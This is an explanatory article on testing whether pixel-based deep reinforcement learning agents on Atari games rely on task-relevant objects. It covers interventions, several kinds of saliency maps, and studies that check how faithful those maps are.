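# Whether deep reinforcement learning agents attend to task-relevant game objects, and how to test it

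## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to attend to an object?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent picks an action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. When the environment is a video game, researchers often give the agent only the screen image, without the rules, a list of objects, or labels showing which pixels are the ball. These agents can play very well, but a high score doesn't show which parts of the image they rely on. An agent that relies on the wrong part may fail as soon as the game changes slightly.

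### How a pixel-based agent works

Most of the research uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s, run on modern computers through a program called the Arcade Learning Environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) calls this program the most widely used benchmark for agents that learn from raw images, and notes that algorithms have exceeded human scores on all of its games. The games suit questions about objects because they contain few objects, and a person can say what each one is for. Pong, for example, has two paddles, a ball and a score display.

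The standard design goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. A raw frame is 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. A short program converts it to grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, then stacks the last four cropped frames into one input of 28,224 numbers. A single frame of Pong cannot show which way the ball is travelling, but stacking four makes movement visible to the network, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains.

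This input passes through two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter. A third layer of 256 units combines the results, and the last layer has one output for each legal action. No part of the network is designed to represent a ball or a paddle, so if it represents objects at all, it learned to do so during training.

The reward is the change in the game score, which Mnih and colleagues clipped to +1, 0 or −1 during training. The agent's objective is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a point 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The 2013 network estimated this return separately for every action, and the agent mostly took the action with the highest estimate. Many later agents, such as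 those in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), instead output a policy and a value estimate. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action *a* given the input *s*. The value estimate is a single number that predicts the return still to come.

An object can affect an agent's value estimate without affecting its choice of actions, or the reverse. For example, changing the number on the score display might shift the value estimate but leave the probability of every action unchanged.

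### Three meanings of attention

Papers on these agents use "attend" in at least three ways, and they slide between them easily.

In one sense, an agent attends to an object if its output is sensitive to the object's pixels. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. When they wrote that their strong Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, they meant that blurring the paddle changed the output a good deal and blurring the ball hardly changed it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used this kind of evidence, and all 46 treated the areas highlighted in the resulting pictures as the agent's focus.

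Attention can also be a component of the network. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent with a layer that gives each location in the processed image a weight, with the weights summing to one, and passes on only the weighted sum. In this sense, the agent attends to an enemy when the enemy's location has a high weight. Mott and colleagues also wanted evidence that the things attended to directly influence the agent's actions, rather than merely correlate with them.

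They were asking about the remaining sense, reliance, which is whether the agent would act differently if the object were different. This is the sense that matters for predicting what an agent will do when the game changes. A bright patch over the ball, or a high weight at its location, may be good evidence of reliance, but we need experiments to establish how good. Atrey and colleagues draw the causal chain that explains why. The game state produces the pixels, the network takes them as input, and its output selects the action. Blurring changes the pixels without changing the game state, so it can create a picture that the game would never draw, and the network's output for such a picture may not mean much.

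### Reliance as a before-and-after comparison

Let *s* be a stack of frames and *s′* the same stack after an intervention, a deliberate change to one object and nothing else. The agent relies on that object to the extent that the action distributions π(·|s) and π(·|s′) differ. A simple measure is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all actions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over actions of π(a|s) · log[π(a|s)/π(a|s′)], which is also 0 for identical distributions but has no upper limit.

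*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives a formal definition close to this one: a policy responds to a variable if some intervention on the variable, in some circumstances, changes the decision. For games, this definition needs to be stricter in two ways. First, a single unusual case can satisfy it, so a tester will want to average the size of the change over many frames. Second, and more seriously, it allows the intervention to affect the decision by changing other variables. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball. If the tester moves the ball and lets the game run, that paddle moves too, so an agent whose actions depend only on the opponent's paddle will act differently and count as responding to the ball. To learn whether the agent relies on the ball itself, the tester has to move the ball while holding the opponent's paddle in place.

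Because the input holds four frames, shifting the ball in only the newest one also changes its apparent speed. A test of position alone has to shift the ball equally in all four. Some agents, including those of Greydanus and colleagues, also carry a memory from earlier frames, so their response to an edited picture can depend on older information about where the ball was.

### Invariance and sensitivity

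A test of attention should check both that an agent responds to relevant objects and that it ignores irrelevant ones. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to robot arms that act on camera images. The arm's action distribution should stay roughly the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the texture of the table or a stray object on it, but should change meaningfully when the object to be handled changes, such as when it is in a different position. They base a training method on these two requirements, which can also be used to test agents that weren't trained that way.

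To attend to an object, an agent must both respond to changes in that object and keep the same action distribution when irrelevant features change. An agent that ignores the screen and chooses up, down and stay with probability one third each meets the second condition, since recolouring the background doesn't affect its choices, but it cannot play. An agent that reacts to every flicker on the screen would pass any test that only checked whether its actions changed when the ball moved.

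A test of sensitivity must use an edit that changes what the agent ought to do. If the ball is well above the agent's paddle and the tester moves it a little higher, the best action is still up, so an unchanged action distribution is not a fault. Even when the distribution changes, the agent may have responded wrongly, since an agent that moves away from the ball is also sensitive to it.

### Two policies with the same score

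In a simplified Pong invented for this example, the agent earns one point for every ball it returns. Heights are in pixels from the bottom of the screen, and the agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall. The ball-follower compares the ball's height with its own paddle's height and moves towards the ball with probability 0.90. It takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.05. The paddle-follower uses the same rule but follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

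During training, the opponent's paddle follows the ball from one pixel away. In a typical frame, the agent's paddle is at height 100, the ball is at 120 and the opponent's paddle is at 119. A policy that follows the ball and a policy that follows the opponent's paddle would both choose up with probability 0.90. They disagree only when the agent's paddle is already within a pixel of the ball's height, where one wrong step doesn't cause a miss. Each policy returns, say, 960 of 1,000 balls.

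Now a tester edits the typical frame. The table gives the probability of "up" for the two policies and for the agent that ignores the screen.

| Frame | Ball-follower | Paddle-follower | Ignores the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (ball 120, opponent 119) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| New background colour | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Ball moved to 80, opponent still at 119 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Opponent moved to 80, ball still at 120 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

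Editing the background does not distinguish the two agents. Moving only the ball changes the ball-follower's distribution by 0.85 on the 0-to-1 measure (a divergence of about 2.5 in natural-log units) and leaves the paddle-follower's unchanged. Moving only the opponent has the opposite effect. This difference affects play if the opponent's paddle is frozen at 80, because the paddle-follower then stays at 80 too. If balls arrive evenly over a range of 160 pixels, its 16-pixel paddle meets about one in ten, so it returns roughly 100 of the next 1,000, while the ball-follower still returns 960.

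No amount of extra play in the original game would have revealed this. The training algorithm works from frames, actions and rewards, and as long as the two heights move together, the policies produce the same record in every way that affects the score. Real Pong is close to the invented game. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) sampled every tenth frame from 100,000 frames of random play and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, and agents trained on real Pong do learn the shortcut.

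This problem occurs throughout machine learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different models that perform equally well on new data similar to the training data. They showed in image recognition, medical prediction and language processing that such models can behave very differently under other conditions, even when only the random seed differs between training runs. Their argument applies directly to game-playing agents, though they did not study them. They distinguish underspecification from a worse case, in which the shortcut predicts better than the intended cue during training, so optimisation favours it. This may be partly true of Pong, since Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which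 could make the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

Watching an agent play also does little to show what it attends to. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with "hint pixels" at the top that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and control agents on frames where those pixels were random. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not distinguish the two groups by their behaviour. Of 31 students who watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 48% said the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy and 35% chose the control.

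So the test has to use situations outside the training game. Blüml and colleagues make the same point when they argue that evaluating agents where they trained masks their reliance on shortcuts. But a frame with the ball at 120 and the opponent at 80 never occurred in training, and a real network, unlike the two invented policies, may not have a consistent rule for it. A large change in its actions might show that it relies on the paddle, or only that the frame is unfamiliar.

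### Relevance belongs to the task

The game determines which objects are relevant, and researchers have to identify them before they can judge whether an agent attends to the right ones. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a criterion from Jong and Stone called policy irrelevance. Roughly, two states can be treated as one if the same action is best in both. By that criterion, a feature is irrelevant if changing it never changes the best action. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, but Delfosse and colleagues note that in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes the ghosts that are safe to eat from the ones that kill.

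Everitt and colleagues instead call an observation material if removing it lowers the best score that any policy could reach. In the invented Pong, this definition makes the ball immaterial as long as the opponent keeps tracking it, because a policy that can't see the ball can still score 960 by following the opponent. Since the definition depends on the score attainable in the training game, it also depends on coincidences in that game. Asking how the best action changes when only the ball moves avoids this problem.

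An agent can rely on an object that has little relevance to its task, such as a score display. The score rarely affects which move is best, although it might determine whether a risk is worth taking in a game that awards an extra life at a set score. In Amidar, a maze game, Atrey and colleagues repeatedly reset the displayed score or replaced it with random numbers. Their agent then earned less reward, typically because it died early, which shows that it relied on the display. One of their hypotheses is that the game runs so predictably that the agent can use the score to look up what to do next.

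River banks are a harder case. In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river and must not hit the sides. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained agents on images with the river removed. These agents scored between 7,900 and 8,200 points, against 7,849 for an agent trained on the ordinary images. They had in effect learned the course through repeated play. When the researchers changed the river's layout, the agents that couldn't see the river fell to between 2,700 and 2,950 points, while the ordinary agent scored 6,689. Whether an agent should attend to the banks therefore depends on whether it is supposed to have learned to fly one fixed course or to handle altered ones.

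## How do saliency maps measure which parts of the screen affect a decision?

A saliency map is the quickest way to look for signs that a trained agent uses the objects known to matter in a game. It scores each part of the input image by how strongly that part affects the network's output, and researchers usually draw the scores as a coloured overlay on the game screen. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 32 works that explain agents with such maps, mostly on Atari games. In 15 of them, the map comes from an attention mechanism built into the network. The methods below don't need such a mechanism and are applied after training.

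A network's "output" can refer to several different numbers. The last layer of a policy network produces one raw number per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Other networks, including the 2013 Atari one, instead estimate the return for each action, called a Q-value. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out that a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. They add that researchers often ignore this when they read a saliency map. The map may highlight an object because it affects which action the agent chooses, or only because it raises or lowers the expected return whatever the agent does.

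### Gradient maps

A gradient map uses the same calculus that trains the network. Training computes how the error would change with each weight. To make a map, the researcher holds the weights fixed and computes how one output, such as the Q-value of the chosen action, would change with the brightness of each pixel. The size of that derivative is the pixel's score.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) write this as a linear approximation in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. Near a particular input s₀, Q(s, a) ≈ w·s + b, where w is the derivative ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀. If a pixel has a large entry in w, a small change to that pixel would change the Q-value a lot. When there are several outputs, the derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, so these maps are also called Jacobian saliency maps. They take little compute because one backward pass through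 the network covers every pixel for a given output. Of the 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues collected, 21 relied on these maps.

A slope describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose part of a network outputs the brightness of the ball's pixel, up to a maximum of 0.5. If the ball's brightness is 0.9, the slope is zero and the map leaves the ball dark, even though erasing the ball would cut the output from 0.5 to zero. Greydanus and colleagues raise a different objection. The change that moves the output fastest may be a speckle of slightly altered pixels that no game would ever draw, so an accurate map may still not show what we want to know about the game. They found Jacobian maps of Atari agents generally poor, so they developed the blur method.

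A variant called Grad-CAM takes derivatives with respect to the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer consists of several coarse grids, each recording where one learned feature appears. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied it to the logit h of a chosen action in three steps:

1. For each grid Lₖ, average the derivative of h over all of the grid's cells. The result, αₖ, measures how much that feature favours the action.
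2. Add the grids together, each multiplied by its αₖ, and pass the sum through a function that leaves positive values alone and squashes negative ones.
3. Enlarge the result to the size of the screen.

The map is smooth and easy to look at, but it cannot separate objects that fall within the same coarse cell. It can also highlight objects that have no obvious connection with the action it was calculated for. In the shooting game BeamRider, Weitkamp and colleagues' map kept highlighting the icons for three unused torpedoes even when the agent chose an action that could not fire one. The agent tended to fire all its torpedoes at the start of each level, and in 300 frames where the researchers kept the torpedoes unspent, it chose an action that would fire one 219 times. The icons may therefore have mattered to the policy, but the map alone can't show whether they did.

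### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Another approach divides the network's output, f(x), among the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced this approach for image classifiers. The method gives each pixel *p* a relevance Rₚ, and the relevances must add up to the output, so Σₚ Rₚ = f(x). The relevances in every layer in between must add up to the same total.

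The calculation starts at the output, whose relevance is simply its value, and works backwards. Each unit hands its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activity of unit *i* multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit *j*. In an invented network, hidden unit A supplies 1.5 of the 2.0 output for "up" and hidden unit B supplies the other 0.5. If two thirds of A's input came from the ball and one third from the paddle, the ball receives 1.0 and the paddle 0.5. If half of B's input came from the paddle and half from the score display, each receives 0.25. The final relevances are 1.0 for the ball, 0.75 for the paddle and 0.25 for the score display, which add up to the original 2.0. The levelled-off ball pixel from the earlier example would keep its credit under this method because it supplied the response,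 even though a slightly brighter ball would not increase that response.

However, Bach and colleagues show that many ways of dividing relevance add up correctly and that some of them make no sense as explanations, so the choice of rule matters. Under the rule above, a black pixel can never receive relevance because its activity is zero, which is a problem if a move is safe because part of the screen is empty. For Atari agents, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) counts only positive contributions in the upper layers, and at the pixels it divides relevance in proportion to the squares of the weights. Black pixels can then receive relevance, but a pixel's share of each unit's relevance no longer depends on what the pixel shows.

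Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used relevance maps on an agent that played Atari Pinball better than people do. After long training, the maps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and showed no relevance for the flippers. The researchers then looked at the games and found that the agent was not using the flippers. It nudged the table to move the ball next to a switch, then kept nudging to roll the ball back and forth over the switch endlessly. In this case the agent's play directly supports the map, since an agent that never uses the flippers has little reason to respond to them.

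Individual maps are hard to compare, so the same researchers also averaged relevance over the pixels of each object. Across six training runs on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, relevance moved first to the ball and the paddle and later to the corners of the wall, where the agent had learned to dig tunnels. Beylier and colleagues sum the relevance within each object over a fixed set of 50 labelled frames and repeat the measurement throughout training. Late in training on Breakout, about 60% of the relevance was on the bricks in agents trained with DQN (the method used for the early Atari networks) and one of its descendants, compared with about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, two methods that learn a policy directly.

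Summing saliency over each object favours large objects, and the bricks cover far more pixels than the ball, so the 60% is not good evidence that the bricks matter more. Comparing algorithms is safer because the frames and bricks are the same for all of them. That comparison also predicted the effect of recolouring the bricks, which ruined the scores of the two algorithms with the most saliency on the bricks and left the other two scores about the same.

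### Blurring one region at a time

Gradient and relevance methods require access to the network's internals, but perturbation methods need only its inputs and outputs. The researcher alters part of the image, runs the network again, and records how much the output changed.

The oldest version, called occlusion, slides a square of a single colour across the image. Greydanus and colleagues decided against it because the square removes information but also adds a colour and four sharp edges, which a network may respond to. In their example, a grey patch makes an image classifier more confident that an image shows an elephant. A grey block could plausibly have a similar effect in Pong, where the paddles are plain rectangles. Greydanus and colleagues used blur instead, which removes detail without adding a new shape. A blurred ball is still there but spread out, so they interpret the blur as making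 the agent less certain of where the ball is.

Their edit blends two pictures:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the current frame, and A is a copy of it after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that is centred on position (i, j) and fades with distance as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result is almost entirely the blurred copy at the centre of the mask and the original frame far from it.

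The next step compares the network's outputs before and after. Write I′ for the same history of frames with only the newest one edited, πᵤ for the list of logits, and V for the value estimate. Then

Policy score = ½ ‖πᵤ(I) − πᵤ(I′)‖²

Value score = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

The double bars mean squaring the change in each logit and adding the squares. Greydanus and colleagues used logits instead of the final probabilities because the maps came out sharper. They scored every fifth position along each axis, so each map of their 80-by-80 input required 256 edited frames. They then enlarged the result and drew the policy scores in blue and the value scores in red. They describe the method as an approximate gradient measured only in the direction of a local blur, and they suspect that this restriction makes the maps easier to interpret.

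Suppose an agent has logits of 2.0 for up, 0.5 for down and 0.1 for stay. Blurring the ball changes the logits to 0.8, 1.4 and 0.1. The changes are 1.2, −0.9 and 0, their squares add up to 2.25, and the saliency score is half of that, or 1.125. Blurring the score display changes the logits to 1.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so its saliency score is half of 0.01, or 0.005. The ball appears 225 times as bright as the score display. Blurring the ball cuts the probability of "up" from 0.73 to 0.30 and makes "down" the most likely action, while blurring the score display lowers "up" only to 0.71.

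The value map could look quite different. Suppose blurring the score display lowered the value estimate from 3.0 to 2.0, while blurring the ball lowered it only to 2.9. Their value scores would be 0.5 and 0.005, respectively, and the score display would be the brightest part of the map.

Blurring an area of even colour doesn't change it, so empty background and the middle of any large plain object always score zero on a saliency map. Squaring the change also discards its direction, so the map doesn't distinguish an object that favours an action from one that counts against it.

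### Painting over whole objects

A blurred patch may cover half a ghost and part of a wall. Iyer and colleagues instead score whole objects. Their program finds the objects by template matching: it slides a small stored picture of, say, a ghost across the frame and marks the places where the two agree closely. It then paints over one object with the background colour, runs the network on the edited frame sₒ, and records the change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

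w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

Unlike the blur score, this score can be positive or negative. A positive w means that the predicted return falls when the object disappears, and Iyer and colleagues call such an object "good". A ghost about to catch Ms. Pac-Man should be "bad", because the predicted return rises without it. By their count, the method needs two runs of the network for each object found, which is usually far fewer than blurring the whole screen takes. However, someone has to supply the templates, and anything without a template gets no score. A map of this kind could not have revealed planted pixels that nobody had listed as an object.

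Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 people. In one task, participants watched a five-second clip of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three object maps came from that clip. They were right 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the other task, participants predicted the agent's next move, and those who saw object maps did about as well as those who saw ordinary screenshots (58.0% against 56.5%). The groups differed clearly on three of the ten trials, with the screenshot group doing better on one and the map group on two. In one of those two, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. The screenshots seem to have led people to predict what a sensible player would do, which works poorly when the agent plays differently.

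### Effects specific to the chosen action

Removing an object can change the agent's prospects without changing what it should do. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but both the blur score and the object score mark it as important because removing it makes every move worse. The blur score adds up changes over all actions, so it also highlights a black pawn whose removal makes another bishop move more attractive but doesn't affect the value of the move Stockfish chose.

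Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two quantities. The first is specificity. Apply softmax to the Q-values to get a share P for each action, then take the drop in the chosen action's share when the feature disappears:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Here â is the chosen action and s′ is the edited input. If an edit raises or lowers all the Q-values by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero, so the white queen is no longer marked as important.

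The second quantity, relevance, measures how little the edit changes the relative probabilities of the actions other than â. A softmax over those actions gives one distribution before the edit and another after it, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the "after" distribution from the "before" one. Relevance is K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 when the two distributions are the same and approaches 0 as D grows. The final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low whenever either is low.

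The table applies three of the scores to the invented agent above. The agent's three numbers serve as logits or Q-values, depending on the method, and every method's edit is assumed to have the same effect. The last row adds a hazard that threatens the agent equally whichever action it takes.

| Edited region | Up, down, stay | Probability of up | Blur score | Object score | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
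| None | 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| Ball | 0.8, 1.4, 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.125 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| Score display | 1.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Hazard | 3.0, 1.5, 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 |

Removing the hazard leaves every probability unchanged, yet the blur score ranks the hazard above the ball. This happens because the blur score measures changes in logits, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. A score of 0 is right for the hazard if the question is whether an object affects what the agent does. But SARFA discards information about what the agent's predictions of reward depend on. Huber and colleagues saw this in real agents. None of the SARFA maps they examined highlighted the in-game score, though the other perturbation methods regularly did.

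Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-level players. The players solved 72% with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, 41% with blur-style maps and 25% with object-style maps. In 100 puzzles, SARFA also matched human experts' choices of important pieces better than the other two methods did. These results show that SARFA maps help people understand good chess moves, but they are weaker evidence about what an agent relies on. Stockfish plays very well, so the pieces that affect its moves probably overlap with those an expert would choose. If an agent won by relying on the wrong object, an accurate map would not match the experts' choices.

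Puri and colleagues also list limits that apply to most perturbation methods. Removing things cannot show the importance of something absent, such as an empty square that a piece needs. The edit may produce a position that the game doesn't allow. Scoring one feature at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other. This matters in Pong, where the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at the same height. An agent that could use either one would hardly react to losing only one of them, so both would look unimportant.

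Hiding many regions at once can avoid this problem. RISE, a method that Huber and colleagues include in their comparison, applies thousands of random masks to the frame, one at a time, and scores each pixel by the average Q-value over the masks that left it visible. Suppose the Q-value is 1 if the agent can see either the ball or the opponent's paddle and 0 if it can see neither, and that each is visible in half of the masks, independently. Pixels on the ball and the paddle then average 1 and all others average 0.75, so the map shows both cues, but this requires many more runs of the network.

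### What the blur maps showed

Greydanus and colleagues made blur maps for six games. In one experiment, they knew in advance what the maps should show because they had added hint pixels, which revealed an expert's move to some agents and were random for the control agents. The maps clearly separated the two groups in all three games tested, and those of the agents with useful hints were bright over the hints. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) observe in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this planted feature is the only one for which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps. It was also an easy test, since the hints were always in the same place and were enough on their own to reveal the expert's move.

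The maps also helped people judge the agents. The 31 students who had compared a hint-reader with a control agent on video watched the same videos again with the maps added. The number who named the control agent as the more robust rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%), and the number who chose the hint-reader fell from 15 (48.4%) to 8 (25.8%). Five could not tell either time. When asked what the hint-reader mainly used, about two thirds said the ball after the plain video, and the same proportion said the hint pixels after seeing the maps. Everyone saw the plain version first, so a second viewing may account for some of the change, but it could hardly explain why so many people named the hint pixels.

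In other games, the researchers used the maps to form hypotheses about the agents' behavior. Several partially trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors they had already cleared and not the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it. In Space Invaders, they had been unsure whether a strong agent was choosing individual targets or firing indiscriminately at dense groups of aliens. The policy map highlighted a single alien before the agent shot at it, which suggested that the agent was aiming.

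Their best-known interpretation concerns a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and barely the ball. After the kill shot, it highlighted only the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability by carrying out a precise series of moves, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

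That may well be right. Weitkamp and colleagues trained a Pong agent that won every round after the first with the same shot and then retreated to a corner, while a version with much less training followed the ball at every step. But the map has another possible explanation. Greydanus and colleagues' agent had a memory of earlier frames, and the blur affected only the newest one, so blurring the ball might barely change the agent's actions even if they depended heavily on the ball. When the researchers weakened the memory by 1% instead of blurring the screen, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, although they warned that any disturbance might have its largest effect at that moment.

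An intervention could distinguish the two explanations by putting the ball on a different path for several frames and checking whether the paddle moves to meet it. Greydanus and colleagues did not test their interpretation this way. Atrey and colleagues list four claims that Greydanus and colleagues made about the Pong agent, and record no experiment supporting any of them.

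## Can saliency maps be trusted to show what an agent relies on?

Untested claims like these were common when Atrey and colleagues surveyed the field. Of the 46 claims they collected, 40 explained what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did, rather than just pointing to a bright region. Only three came with any further experiment.

Those three tests were simple. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. They also turned the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept trying to shoot from the left, as it had learned to, and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had never learned to surface when its submarine ran low on oxygen. They ran several games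 and found that the agent died mainly from suffocation.

Some of the other claims were worded so that no experiment could settle them. One paper held that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show that an agent had not misunderstood a diver. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for claims instead:

{objects X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

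In Breakout, for example, players often try to open a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind it. If a saliency map highlights the bricks, a researcher might claim that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to aim the ball at it. The map shows whether the bricks are salient, and the agent's play shows where it sends the ball. To test whether the agent identifies tunnels, the researcher has to change the game and check whether the result matches what the claim predicts.

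Atrey and colleagues sort such changes by what they alter. A *distortion*, such as the blurring or masking behind most saliency maps, changes the pixels but not the game state. A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept being tested, such as shifting the whole wall sideways with the tunnel intact. A *fat-hand* intervention unintentionally changes something else that matters. Teleporting the player's character is one example, because it also changes the distance to every enemy. Moving the ball in Pong is another if the opponent's paddle then follows it.

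### Three explanations put to the test

Atrey and colleagues ran their own experiments in Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets a researcher set any part of the game state. They trained agents with A2C on Breakout and Amidar, formed a hypothesis from the saliency maps, and then changed the game state to test it.

The Breakout hypothesis was that the agent recognises tunnels in the bricks. If so, it should produce a similar saliency map wherever the tunnel is, so the researchers shifted the bricks sideways by various distances. The saliency on the tunnel became weaker when they moved it left and stronger when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right in the original frame, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The saliency still depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, which is not what one would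 expect of an agent with a general concept of a tunnel.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers edited the score in four ways: they reset it or replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps, fixed it at one value for a whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps and measured the average saliency in a box around the score. All four edits changed how much reward the agent earned, by differing amounts, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to its pattern in the unedited game.

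For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274. The paper's main text calls all but one statistically insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The discrepancy matters little, because successive steps of a game are not independent observations, and even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for only about 7.5% of the variance. Scoring may also have produced some of the correlation, because when an agent died early, the researchers froze its reward and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which could link the two measures by itself.

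The saliency maps correctly showed that the score display mattered, so this result is not the plain failure it is often taken to be. However, the maps' brightness could not predict how much harm a given edit would do.

Enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached, which suggested the third hypothesis, that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object-based maps showed only weak correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency, positive for some enemies and negative for others. When the researchers then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away, the correlations for the five enemies were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

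In the blur maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, the correlation disappeared for four of them and shrank to −0.13 for the other. Something that tends to accompany a nearby enemy, such as the player's position in the maze, may have produced the original pattern.

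These experiments cover two games and one training algorithm. In the Breakout and enemy experiments, the researchers measured changes in saliency but not in the agent's actions. An agent could dodge enemies well while its map stayed the same. Huber and colleagues also object that when a hypothesis fails, we can't tell whether the map misrepresented the agent or the researcher misread an accurate map. For example, if the Breakout agent had learned to use a tunnel only on the right, an accurate map should change when the tunnel moves.

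### Do the highlighted pixels carry the decision?

Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods without relying on human interpretation. They used DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, with 1,000 frames from each game. Four of the methods were occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA and RISE. The fifth, LIME, splits the frame into patches of similar pixels, deletes many different combinations of patches, and fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output from which patches are present.

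Their first test came from Adebayo and colleagues, who proposed it for image classifiers. The researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time starting from the output, and makes a new map after each step. If the map reflects what the network learned, it should change a great deal. Most of the methods passed, but the blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. This is a serious fault, because the output layer turns the network's internal activity into preferences for particular actions.

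To find the cause, the researchers replaced the blur with black circles, which made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of summing the changes over all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. A plausible explanation is that a region with a large effect on the hidden layers will produce a large total change in the outputs whether the last layer is trained or random. The trained weights determine which actions' outputs rise and which fall, and the blur score discards that information when it squares and adds the changes.

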